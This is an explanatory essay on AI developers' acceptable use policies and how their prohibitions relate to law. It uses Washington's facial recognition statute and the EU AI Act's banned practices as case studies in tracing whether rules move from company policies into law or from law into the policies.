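# AI Companies' Acceptable Use Policies as a Source of Law

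## What acceptable use policies are and what they forbid

An acceptable use policy is a binding list of what users may not do with an AI model. The model's developer writes and publishes it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have one, and such policies usually forbid uses such as fraud, harassment, malware and child sexual abuse material.

Acceptable use policies are older than AI. Employers, schools, libraries and websites have long used them to tell people what they may not do with a computer or an account. A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, can handle so many tasks that its developer needs rules against uses it canneasily prevent through design. The Stanford researcher Kevin Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, finds one of the closest parallels in 3D printers, which can also make almost anything. Some public libraries forbid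 patrons to print ghost guns, sex toys or swastikas.

Some of the same prohibitions now appear in statutes, regulations and government contracts. Lawmakers may have taken a given rule from a company, a company may have copied the law, or both may have drawn on an older source. The origin matters because a company writes its policy without a public vote and can change it at any time, while a statute can take years to amend.

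### How the rules bind

A company cannot legislate, so its policy binds people through agreement. When a developer keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, the agreement is usually the terms of service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract between the company and the user that includes the acceptable use policy, and anyone who opens the service accepts them. When a developer lets people download the model, the agreement is a copyright licence. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets the public copy and modify the model for free on condition that they follow a separate use policy, which is "incorporated by reference" and so is part of the licence. A person accepts the licence by clicking a button, or by using or passing on any part of the model. Of the 30 developers that Klyman examined, 15 kept their rules in terms of service, 10 in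 a standalone document and 5 in a licence.

The chain often extends beyond the first customer. Meta also sells access to newer models through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software call the model. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, keeps a copy of the terms for that service. They require a business that builds a product on Meta's models to make its own customers comply with the policy, and to answer for them if they don't, so someone who has never heard of the policy can breach it.

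Only the developer can change the rules. Meta released those API terms on July 8, 2026 and had revised them by August 5. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has fourteen entries since February 2021. The earliest confirms that customers may not build tweet and Instagram generators. Klyman notes that large corporate customers can sometimes negotiate looser terms, but individuals cannot.

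The first response to a forbidden request is often a refusal by the model or a block by a filter. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user, or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Google's enforcement page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated detection and human review. Google notifies users of confirmed breaches, and after repeated breaches it may remove their access to the AI products or restrict their whole Google account, subject to appeal. Meta may terminate its licence for any breach, after which the licensee must delete the model, but Meta cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines.

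### Other documents that look similar

An acceptable use policy governs what users do with a model. Anthropic's, for example, forbids users to modify biological agents, such as viruses, to make them spread more easily. Developers also set rules for the model's own behaviour, which they apply by training the model to refuse certain requests or by adding a classifier, a program that screens prompts and answers. These rules usually cover more than the acceptable use policy does. Klyman points out that many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text.

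A model card, the information sheet that a developer publishes with a model, may list the same request as outside the model's intended uses. The card is not an enforceable contract, and licences and terms of service seldom refer to it, so ignoring it usually has no contractual consequence.

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published plan for testing for and containing catastrophic risks. In the case of the virus, a framework would commit the company to finding out whether its model gives serious help with such work, and to adding safeguards if it does. The framework binds the developer, at first only by its own promise, whereas the acceptable use policy binds users. A law that holds a company to its safety framework therefore regulates the company but does not determine what the public may do with the model.

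### What 30 policies banned in 2024

Klyman's study is the most systematic count of what these policies contained as of April 2024. He started from an existing list of developers and searched each one's terms of service, then the licence of its best-known model, then any separate document that either of these made binding. He read every policy line by line and listed each distinct prohibited use. He then went through all the policies again, marking a 1 where a policy named a use in nearly identical language and a 0 where it did not. The resulting grid covers 30 developers and 127 use restrictions.

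Misinformation and harassment were the most common targets, each appearing in 26 of the 30 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children followed, in 21 policies each. Far fewer developers named political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7), surveillance (7) or plagiarism (4). The nine that restricted political uses such as campaigning and lobbying were all startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule.

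More policies explicitly ban misinformation than child abuse material, which Klyman reads as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. Another explanation is that all 30 policies also ban illegal content in general, so a drafter could leave child abuse material off the list without permitting it. The whole count records only explicit wording, so it doesn't show that the 23 policies that never mentioned weapons allowed arms trafficking. More than 40 of the 127 categories concern content that may be illegal anyway, and to that extent the policies repeat the law.

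The lists varied widely in length. Anthropic's named 69 prohibited uses, and Cohere's and OpenAI's named 46 each. Perplexity's had 12, the fewest of any closed developer. Among open developers, which let people download their models, Stability AI and Meta had 44 each and the Technology Innovation Institute, in Abu Dhabi, had 6. Open developers banned slightly more uses on average (24.5, against 20 for closed developers), even though they have less control over users. Klyman suggests that many of them reuse a long standard licence, and that it is easy to ban a use when nobody expects the developer to enforce the ban.

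He also compared the policies in pairs by their agreement rate, the share of the 127 categories that both policies ban or both leave out. The rate was above 0.9 among the policies of Databricks and two research coalitions, BigCode and BigScience. It was below 0.6 between Anthropic's policy and those of six other developers whose models Amazon's cloud service also distributed, including Cohere and Meta.

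These rates count it as agreement when neither company names a use, so two short lists can score high without overlapping. The Technology Innovation Institute named 6 uses and the company Together named 7, and the pair would have scored 0.90 even if their lists had nothing in common. Anthropic's low scores are harder to explain by length. Its list was 23 entries longer than Cohere's, but that difference alone would have allowed a rate as high as 0.82. Their actual rate was below 0.6, which means the two companies had chosen substantially different uses to name. In 2024, then, the industry had no single code for a legislature to copy.

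Baidu and DeepSeek, both Chinese companies, banned content that subverts state power or undermines national unity. Klyman traces that language to Chinese government guidance on generative AI.

### The policies now

Four of the five largest American developers each publish their current policy as a single document, so these policies can be compared directly. OpenAI's took effect on November 20, 2026 and Anthropic's, according to ConductAtlas, on November 12. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI, and SpaceXSI (2026) dates the current text to August 14. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has been in place since December 17, 2024.

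| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans development, procurement and use, conventional arms included | Bans design, production and targeting software | No separate ban | Bans biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons |
| Politics | Bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Bans deception, voter suppression and disruption of elections | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | No separate ban |
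| Sexual content | Bans non-consensual content and sexual content about minors | Bans all explicit content | Bans pornography | Bans pornographic likenesses of real people and sexual content about children |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Requires human review | Requires a qualified reviewer and disclosure to the person affected | Requires human supervision | Bans them |

Anthropic has narrowed its rule on politics since Klyman's count. He recorded a ban on political uses such as campaigning; the current policy forbids fake candidates, concealed robocalls and voter suppression, but not campaigning as such. OpenAI has kept its ban. Both companies now forbid promoting eating disorders. In 2024 only four of the 30 developers did, and neither company was among them. Anthropic also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The other three policies have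 no such rule.

OpenAI dropped an explicit ban on military uses in January 2024. It now requires its own review and approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work. Companies that resell direct access to its models also need approval. These approval requirements partly revive an older practice, since OpenAI made customers register their applications until late 2022. The longest addition is a detailed section that prohibits using OpenAI's models to produce training material for rival models. OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), describes that section as a clarification of existing restrictions.

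xAI has travelled furthest. Klyman listed its Grok-1 model among those released with no use policy at all. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), from December of that year, fitted its bans into about a dozen short lines. The 2026 version is several times longer and names particular abuses, including "undressing or nudifying real persons". Google went the other way and barely moved. In Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company presented its December 2024 rewrite as simpler language with no new rules.

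Meta's rules vary by product. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* opens in almost the same words as the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* that Klyman coded. For several recent Llama models, however, Meta also does not license the versions that handle images to companies or individuals based in the EU. Since version 3.1, Meta has let people train other models on Llama's outputs if they give attribution, but its July 2026 API terms prohibit this where the new model would compete with Meta's.

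The terms for Meta's own chatbot also changed in 2026. *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, in The Ledger, a newsletter on companies' terms, reported that the global terms no longer included six bans on practices such as social scoring and predictive policing. The bans used the language of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The next issue's *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes* found all six in Meta's global acceptable use policy. OpenAI's current list includes bans similar to several of them. Companies thus visibly take the wording of some of their bans from legislation.

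### One clause at work

Anthropic's rule against tracking people shows how such a clause works. A police department might rent an investigation tool that a software firm runs on Anthropic's model, Claude. A detective might then want the tool to go through six months of a suspect's phone location records.

The policy covers both the firm and the detective because it applies to everyone who submits inputs, including end users of other companies' products. The clause forbids users from targeting or tracking a person without consent by monitoring their location, communications or associations. It also applies to previously collected data, and it lists monitoring in law enforcement investigations as an example. It clearly covers the detective's request.

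There are exceptions for tracking that people have agreed to, such as the fraud checks bank customers accept, and for anonymised analysis, journalism and content moderation. The police may also use Claude for legal research. None of these exceptions covers the detective, and the clause has no exception for warrants, so a search that a judge has approved can still break Anthropic's rules. However, under the policy's introduction, the company may agree different restrictions with certain government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the safeguards are adequate.

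Anthropic also decides whether a breach has occurred. Its Safeguards Team monitors use, the company may act on suspicion, and the policy names no outside arbiter. Meta likewise interprets its own rules. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the ban on operating critical infrastructure would stop an electric company from using Llama to manage Burlington's grid, and invites anyone with a prohibited use to write in for case-by-case consideration. Meta's licence sends disputes to California's courts, but they would be interpreting a contract that Meta wrote.

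### Routes into law

A use restriction applies only to people who accept the policy, and only as long as the company keeps it. It can gain wider or firmer force in four ways. The first is copying, in which a legislature or regulator writes the substance of a company's prohibition into a public rule. The second is legal reference, in which a law requires, interprets or enforces the company's own document without copying its content. The EU AI Act does this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies. The third is contract, in which a government agency buying a model accepts the seller's restrictions as terms. The fourth is political pressure after a dispute, such as the one behind ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) for February 27. On that day, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not lift its bans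 on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

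## How to tell where a legal prohibition came from

Suppose a state bans its police from using facial recognition to track people without a warrant, and a software company's terms already contain a similar ban. The two texts would look alike whether the legislature copied the company, both followed a court decision, or the company anticipated the bill and changed its terms.

Call it migration when a law adopts a rule for which a company policy is a documented source. Call it reverse flow when a company policy adopts a rule that first appeared in a law or a bill. A claim of migration has to pass four tests:

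1. The company's rule came first.
2. The wording or structure of the two rules matches.
3. Records document a channel from the company to the lawmakers, such as drafting, testimony, lobbying or a sponsor's statement.
4. No earlier common source explains both rules.

### What each part can prove

Timing can rule out a company's policy as the source of a law, but it can't prove that the policy was the source, because legislators may have arrived at the same rule independently. The company's rule has to predate the bill's first public draft, since legislators often work on a bill for a year or more before a governor signs it. Checking this requires a dated copy of the policy, because developers often rewrite their policies. Even if the policy came first, the company may have banned something because it expected a bill, in which case the idea came from the legislature.

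Matching wording is stronger evidence of a shared origin when the wording is unusual. Two texts could both forbid "fraud" just because it is an ordinary English word, but if they share a long phrase, the same exceptions in the same order, or the same grammatical slip, then almost certainly one draws on the other or both draw on a third text. The match alone can't show which of these happened, or which text came first. Different wording is only weak evidence against a shared origin, because committees amend bills and professional drafters rephrase them, so a rule can keep its substance while losing most of its original words.

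Records can show how a rule could have passed from a company's acceptable use policy into a bill. The best evidence would be a draft from the company in the sponsor's files, or a statement by the sponsor that the policy was the model. A company's testimony for the bill is weaker evidence, since the company may be supporting a bill that someone else wrote. A lack of records proves little, because the company and the sponsor may have discussed the bill by phone.

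The fourth part requires showing that no older statute has the same rule. A single such statute can rule out a case, but nobody can search every older statute, so a pass is always provisional.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence for another reason. Klyman's 127 bans cover so much that someone who starts with a legal prohibition and looks for a similar ban will nearly always find one.

### Microsoft and Washington's facial recognition law

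Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law, SB 6280, covers a narrower technology than a general-purpose model, but its origins are unusually well documented. The record starts in December 2018 with Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, a post that urged governments to start passing laws on the technology in 2019. The post lists what legislation should require and, separately, six principles for Microsoft's own conduct. Microsoft (2018) repeated those principles later that month and planned to put them into operation by the end of March 2019.

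Only one of Microsoft's six facial recognition principles restricts how customers may use the technology. Microsoft promised to "prohibit in our terms of service" the use of facial recognition for unlawful discrimination. In the other five, it made commitments such as documenting the technology's limitations, encouraging customers to seek consent, and not deploying it for police surveillance where Microsoft believed this would endanger democratic freedoms.

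Washington's legislators moved quickly, holding the first hearing on a broad privacy bill with sections on facial recognition on January 22, 2019 (Washington State Legislature, *Senate Bill Report SB 5376*, 2019). A House bill, *HB 1854*, had largely the same contents. Neither became law. In January 2020 Senator Joe Nguyen introduced SB 6280, which covered only state and local government agencies, and Governor Jay Inslee signed it on March 31. The table compares Microsoft's proposals for legislation with the House bill and with the signed law, as described in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* (2020), a defence of the law by the company's president, Brad Smith.

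| Subject | Microsoft's proposals, December 2018 | HB 1854, 2019 | SB 6280 as signed, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing surveillance | Only with a court order or in an emergency | Same, in nearly the same words | Only with a warrant, with a court order to find a missing person or identify a dead one, or in "exigent circumstances" |
| Human review | "Meaningful human review" before consequential decisions about consumers | Same phrase, for businesses' decisions with legal or similar effects | Same phrase, for agencies' decisions |
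| Outside testing | Vendors give independent testers a technical interface | Same, in nearly the same words | Agencies may use only services that offer such an interface |
| Capabilities and limitations | Vendors explain them in documentation | Same, in nearly the same words | Agencies train their staff in them |
| Discrimination | Existing law continues to apply | Vendors' contracts must forbid unlawful discrimination | Agencies may not use the technology on people because of protected characteristics |
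| Notice | A conspicuous notice counts as consent | Same, if the consumer has some means of choice | Agencies give public notice before use; no rule for businesses |

The surveillance clause is the strongest evidence that HB 1854 drew on Microsoft's proposal. Microsoft proposed that police should conduct "ongoing surveillance of specified individuals in public spaces" only with a court order or in "an emergency involving imminent danger or risk of death or serious physical injury". HB 1854 has both phrases and the same two exceptions in the same order. It also repeats the redundant "where" with which Microsoft began the second exception, although the word is ungrammatical there after "either". The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5376* has the same "where". Two drafters working independently would be very unlikely to produce all of these matches.

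By 2020 the legislative text matched Microsoft's proposal less closely. The Washington State Legislature's *SSB 6280*, a committee version from that January, kept the phrase about imminent danger. But it required a search warrant where Microsoft had proposed a court order, and it allowed ongoing surveillance only where this might yield evidence of a serious crime. In an emergency, the agency's director had to approve the surveillance in writing, and the agency had to obtain a warrant within 48 hours. The signed law replaced the emergency phrase with "exigent circumstances" and extended the restriction to real-time identification and persistent tracking. The best evidence of borrowing is in the drafts between the 2018 post and the final statute, so a comparison of only those two would miss it.

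Other parts of the law have no counterpart among Microsoft's proposals. Agencies must tell criminal defendants before trial that they used the technology, and may not use it to record how people exercise their First Amendment rights. They must also publish reports on its accuracy and its effects on privacy, and hold community meetings.

#### Microsoft's part in the drafting

The link between Microsoft and the legislation is clearest for 2019. *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, a January 2020 WIRED article copied by MacSurfer, reports that Microsoft helped draft the 2019 bill. Microsoft representatives also testified for the Senate bill at both of its committee hearings. At the January 2020 hearing on SB 6280, only Nguyen and Ryan Harkins, Microsoft's senior director of public policy, spoke in favour, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report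 SB 6280* (2020).

Nguyen worked for Microsoft as a program manager, and Smith acknowledged this when he thanked Nguyen for his work on the law. Washington's state legislators are part-time, and Nguyen told WIRED he would love not to need the Microsoft job, but "because I have three kids and a mortgage that's reality". He said that he was concerned about misuse of the technology, that the bill would need many votes besides his own, and that he had also met with Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple.

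Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* says more bluntly that a Microsoft employee wrote the law. Nguyen did work for Microsoft, but he was also an elected senator with nine co-sponsors. His job establishes a conflict of interest, but not that Microsoft wrote SB 6280. Microsoft's help with the 2019 Senate bill is better evidence of the company's role, because much of its wording already appears there and Nguyen was not a sponsor. In KUOW's *Microsoft President Brad Smith on consumer privacy*, Smith played down the company's role in the companion privacy bill of 2020, saying Microsoft was "one of many companies and groups that have offered ideas".

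Microsoft also influenced what the legislature left out. In 2019 House members added a requirement that companies certify, before deployment, that their technology worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft then opposed the House version of the bill it had helped to draft, the two chambers could not agree, and the bill died. SB 6280 relied on outside testing instead. Its January 2020 version required a vendor whose service showed material and unfair differences between groups to carry out a plan to address them.

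IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarised a stricter, bipartisan alternative that would have barred state and local governments from using the technology until it met certain requirements, such as a report from the state attorney general that it was not biased. Senator Reuven Carlyle, the main sponsor of the privacy bills, objected to government deciding "that a commercial application can or can't be used". A clause-by-clause comparison can't show whether a company helped to defeat a rule like this, because the defeated rule doesn't appear in the statute.

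#### Critics and defenders

Smith presented the law as a way out of a deadlock over whether to ban facial recognition, and called it "an early and important model". Nguyen made a more practical case in Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020), saying that agencies were already using the technology "without much concern for the moral implications" and that his bill would add checks and balances.

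The ACLU of Washington wanted a moratorium on facial recognition so that the communities most affected could decide whether police should use it at all. It argued that the first version of SB 6280, "strongly supported by Microsoft", would have weakened privacy protections in the state constitution. It objected that the final law still let agencies use facial recognition to deny people housing or health care as long as a human reviewed the decision. It also objected that the warrant rule covered only three kinds of use, which left agencies free to scan a crowd at a football stadium, that the law had no enforcement mechanism, and that the governor had vetoed a task force with seats for community representatives.

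The state's sheriffs and police chiefs also opposed the bill, arguing that nobody can expect privacy in public and that police should therefore not need a warrant. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* notes that they and the ACLU opposed it "for essentially opposite reasons". This has no bearing on who wrote the text, though supporters might take it as a sign of balance. The law had several authors by March 2020. The ACLU conceded that House lawmakers had improved later versions, and Smith thanked both Nguyen and Representative Debra Entenman, who had sponsored one of the moratorium bills.

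#### Does the case pass?

The ideas behind the law are older than Microsoft's post. Microsoft itself tied its surveillance proposal to *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision that police generally need a warrant for phone location records. Academics had called for human oversight of AI systems for years, as Quartz points out. Supporters of the 2019 Senate bill told the committee that the bill combined parts of European, Californian and federal law. The idea of a warrant requirement has a common source, but none of these sources accounts for the long shared phrases, and the 2019 wording almost certainly came from Microsoft.

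But the lawmakers drew on Microsoft's recommendations for legislation, and hardly at all on its rules for customers. The one clear overlap with a use restriction is the ban on unlawful discrimination. HB 1854 would have required vendors to put this ban in their contracts, much as Microsoft had promised to do, but the bill did not pass. Microsoft had announced its own version first but did not plan to apply it until the end of March 2019, about two months after the first hearing on the Senate bill, and the conduct was already illegal. SB 6280 is therefore strong evidence that a company can get its preferences written into law, but only weak evidence that an acceptable use policy can become law.

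### When the same clause turns up in five states

After Nguyen introduced his bill, lawmakers in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota took up similar ones. Quartz found nearly identical language on human review in all of them. Each bill required that reviewers "have the authority to alter the decision under review" and receive periodic training, but gave little detail on how they should do the job. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology told Quartz that the resemblance was "just evidence of [the technology companies'] influence".

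He may well be right, since Quartz also reports that Microsoft lobbied for these bills. But states also copy each other. A legislator in Idaho could have taken the clause from Washington's bill without speaking to a lobbyist, and the text would look the same. So the five states may be one case of a company's words entering law and four copies of it, rather than five separate cases. We would need records from each state to find out.

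Company policies spread in a similar way. Klyman notes that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, use Meta's Llama 2 licence. Their developers reused one company's document, but a legislator who saw the same ban attached to thousands of models might conclude that the industry had reached a consensus.

### A case that runs the other way

Some bans in Baidu's and DeepSeek's policies almost certainly came from the Chinese state. Both companies forbade users to generate content "subverting state power, overthrowing the socialist system, and undermining national unity", and both protected the state's honour and its religious policy. A third Chinese developer, 01.ai, had a shorter ban on "harming national security". Klyman attributes this wording to the Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, guidance from February 2024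 that specifies 31 risks developers must prohibit, including subverting state power.

The wording is distinctive, and a company would have little commercial reason to invent it. The guidance also tells developers what to ban, which makes it a more direct channel than anything in the Washington record. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, adopted in July 2023, go further and require providers to act against users who break the law. The measures list warnings, limits on functions and suspension of service, much the same sanctions that American developers reserve the right to impose in their policies.

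Timing is the weakest part of the case. Klyman's table of policies dates from April 2024, two months after the guidance, and does not record when either company first used these phrases. If Baidu was already using them in 2023, it can't have taken them from the February guidance. It would probably still have taken them from a Chinese rule, but an earlier one.

The two companies' policies also agree on more than 90% of Klyman's 127 categories. The guidance is enough to explain this overlap, even if neither company ever read the other's terms. Without the guidance, the natural guess would be that one company had copied the other.

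It is generally easier to show that a company took a prohibition from a law than that a legislature took one from a company's policy, because companies have to obey the law and legislatures never have to follow companies. But a company can also borrow a prohibition without a legal duty to do so. Meta's global terms contained bans in the language of the EU AI Act, although the Act does not govern most of the people who accept those terms.

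### Crimes older than any AI policy

Many acceptable use policies and a growing number of laws about AI prohibit child sexual abuse material and fraud. Both were crimes long before anyone wrote a policy for a language model. Suppose a state now makes it an offence to defraud people with AI-generated voices. Several developers banned scams years earlier, the wording might match, and the developers' lobbyists might well have testified for the bill. The case would pass the first three parts of the test but would not show migration, because the developers had taken the ban on fraud from the criminal law.

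The same problem affects the rest of Klyman's 40-odd categories of potentially illegal content, such as defamation, drugs, malware and prostitution. He thinks developers adopted these bans partly to reduce their own liability, in which case existing law would be the reason for the bans as well as their source.

When a legislature creates a new offence, each policy's general ban on illegal content covers it without any edit. If a developer later adds the offence to its list by name, someone comparing the documents could mistake the date of that edit for the date the rule began, even though the rule had applied to users since the law took effect.

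A new statute that touches an old crime usually adds something, so it would be too strict to dismiss every such law. The statute might cover images that show no real child, or make the developer liable for what a user does. The sensible procedure is to set aside whatever older law already forbade and apply the four parts to the rest. In the example of the cloned voices, the ban on fraud would be set aside. If the statute also required every synthetic voice to identify itself as a machine, the origin of that duty would have to be traced separately, and a company's disclosure rule could turn out to be part of its history.

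A match between a law and a developer's policy is more informative when the banned content or use is generally legal. Klyman takes such bans as a sign of developers' own priorities. Examples include bans on political campaigning, content that promotes eating disorders, and using a model's outputs to train a rival model. If a legislature banned one of these in a developer's words, fewer older sources could explain the match.

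A legal prohibition that matches a company's policy may still have an older source. Several developers restrict medical, legal and financial advice, for example, but all three fields were heavily regulated before chatbots existed. A state's ban on chatbots posing as doctors may come more from its medical licensing board than from any company's terms.

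## The EU AI Act's banned practices compared with company policies

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans a short list of AI practices. Few of them were previously crimes in their own right, so when a company's policy forbids the same practice in similar words, the company is less likely to have taken the ban from an older criminal statute. The EU institutions also published drafts at each stage, so readers can date each ban and sometimes a single phrase.

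### What Article 5 forbids

The list of 2024 has eight entries. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the full wording. In plain terms, the article forbids:

- subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to the same effect
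- social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
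- biometric categorisation, which means using data such as faces or voices to infer someone's race, politics, union membership, religion or philosophy, sex life or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions for missing people, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes.

Most of these bans apply both to providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the EU market, and to deployers, the organisations or people who use one. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not count as deployers, but acceptable use policies bind them too. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

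What each ban covers depends on its conditions as well as its heading. A bank may legally rate its customers if the rating is justified and stays within its context, and an employer may infer emotions for safety reasons. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), an academic study, divides the bans into absolute and relative ones and describes their scope as limited.

The eight bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on them two days later.

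### How the list grew

Of the banned practices, social scoring has the longest history. In June 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, recommended banning mass scoring of individuals by AI. The Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a White Paper in February 2020 and a full draft of the Act in April 2021. Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the law followed in June 2024, as Smuha recounts in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

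The April 2021 draft had only four bans: subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by or for public authorities, and live biometric identification by police. It allowed police to use AI to assess whether a particular person was likely to offend, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. For emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, it mainly required whoever used the system to tell people about it.

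In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. It also widened the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities to include those caused by their social or economic situation. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed the other four bans, which cover crime prediction, face scraping, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation.

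The December 2023 compromise then narrowed Parliament's bans. Parliament had wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards too, and its ban had no exception for medical or safety uses. It had also wanted to ban crime prediction based on profiling, but the final text bans it only when the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or personality. A company policy that includes these qualifications almost certainly draws on the compromise or the final law.

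### An early loan from the draft

The earliest clear case of wording passing from the EU AI Act into a usage policy is the 2022 licence for BLOOM, a language model from the research coalition BigScience. The licence forbids users to exploit a group's vulnerabilities so as to "materially distort the behavior of a person pertaining to that group". The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act has the same phrase with British spelling. "Pertaining to that group" is an odd way to say "in that group", and two drafters are unlikely to have chosen it independently. The final Act has "belonging to that group" instead, so BigScience must have used the draft.

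Other developers then reused the licence. Klyman found that Databricks' and BigCode's policies named almost the same uses as BigScience's. An EU phrase could spread this way to developers who had never read the Act.

BigScience's licence also forbade predicting that an individual would commit a crime, about a year before Parliament proposed a ban. There is no documented evidence that the licence influenced Parliament. The 2021 draft of the Act had already listed this use as high-risk, and civil rights groups such as Fair Trials had been campaigning for a European ban.

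### Anthropic's policy in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's policy of September 15, 2023 dates from the middle of the negotiations over the Act. It forbade businesses to use Claude for predictive policing, facial recognition, covert tracking or rating people on "their trustworthiness or social behavior". It had no clause on emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, although Parliament had proposed three months earlier to ban both.

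Anthropic may have taken the word "trustworthiness" from the Commission's 2021 draft, which defined social scoring as rating people's trustworthiness on the basis of their social behaviour. The final ban does not use the word. English-language reports on China's social credit system also used it constantly, and they could have influenced both the draft and Anthropic's policy. Borrowing from the draft is likely, but a single ordinary word is not enough to prove it.

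Anthropic's ban on predictive policing is harder to trace. The company listed it next to battlefield management, which has no counterpart in Article 5, and used none of Parliament's wording. Americans had been arguing about predictive policing software for years, and Santa Cruz, California, had banned its police from using it in 2020.

The evidence is much stronger for the next version, Anthropic's policy of June 6, 2024, which added clauses on manipulation, vulnerable people, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The table compares its wording of five bans with the wording in the Act and in OpenAI's current policy.

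| Practice | Article 5 | Anthropic, June 2024 | OpenAI, current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting vulnerability | "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" | Same phrase, word for word | "exploit people's vulnerabilities" |
| Social scoring | "evaluation or classification of natural persons" on social behaviour or personality | Scores for "trustworthiness or social behavior" | "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior" |
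| Emotion recognition | At work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | Everywhere, without exceptions | Same settings and exceptions as the Act |
| Biometric categorisation | Six named traits | Same six traits, in the same order | Biometric classification, including "inferring sensitive attributes" |
| Crime prediction | Based "solely" on profiling or personality traits | All predictive policing | "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling" |

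The biometric clause is the strongest evidence that Anthropic drew on the Act. It lists the same categories in the same order: race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. This list matches the Act more closely than it matches the EU's general data protection law (GDPR), the obvious candidate for a common source. The GDPR gives special protection to similar categories of data, but it puts beliefs before union membership and also includes genetic and health data.

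Anthropic's drafters had plenty of time to read the Act before their policy took effect. Negotiators had settled its substance in December 2023, and Parliament had approved the text in March 2024. Comparing only the official dates is therefore misleading, because the policy took effect a week before the Act's official date, June 13, 2024, and eight months before Article 5 began to apply.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to draw on the Act, because it had opened its Claude chatbot to European consumers in May 2024. It took the wording of some clauses from the Act but chose how far to extend them. For example, its ban on emotion recognition covered a shop that wanted to gauge its customers' moods, which Article 5 does not prohibit.

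### OpenAI's policy in 2025

OpenAI followed later and more openly. Its changelog entry for January 29, 2025, four days before Article 5 began to apply, mentions clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws". The entry does not mention the EU, so only the timing suggests a link to the Act.

OpenAI's policy of October 29, 2025, as copied on the website of its customer Databricks, has a list under the heading "Respect privacy" that closely tracks Article 5 of the Act. The list covers facial recognition databases, live biometric identification, social scoring, emotion recognition and crime prediction. The current version still has all five, and elsewhere forbids users to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Together, these clauses touch on all eight of the Act's original bans.

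The details of OpenAI's policy suggest that its wording came from the final law rather than Parliament's 2023 text. The policy limits its emotion clause to workplaces and educational settings, with an exception "when necessary for medical or safety reasons", a combination absent from the 2023 text. Its crime clause includes "solely", a qualifier added late in the Act's drafting. For a facial recognition database, the policy requires the consent of the "data subject", a standard term in EU data protection law that American drafters rarely use.

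OpenAI also draws the link itself in *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, a help page for customers. The page lists the eight bans in roughly the Act's order and says that OpenAI's usage policies and other terms also bar these practices. It is undated, but it mentions the Commission's guidance on prohibited practices, so its present text is probably no older than February 2025. This is about as good as evidence of reverse flow gets, because the law came first, the wording matches, and the company connects the two.

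OpenAI's bans are often broader than the Act's. On its help page, OpenAI tells customers to avoid practices that are illegal under the Act "if they are located or established in the EU", but its usage policy has no such limit. An employer in Ohio that used OpenAI's models to read its workers' moods would breach its contract with OpenAI without breaking EU law. OpenAI also leaves out most of the Act's exceptions. Article 5 lets police use live facial recognition to find an abducted child if national law permits it and a judge or independent authority approves. OpenAI's ban has no exception for this, although the company can grant one to an approved partner.

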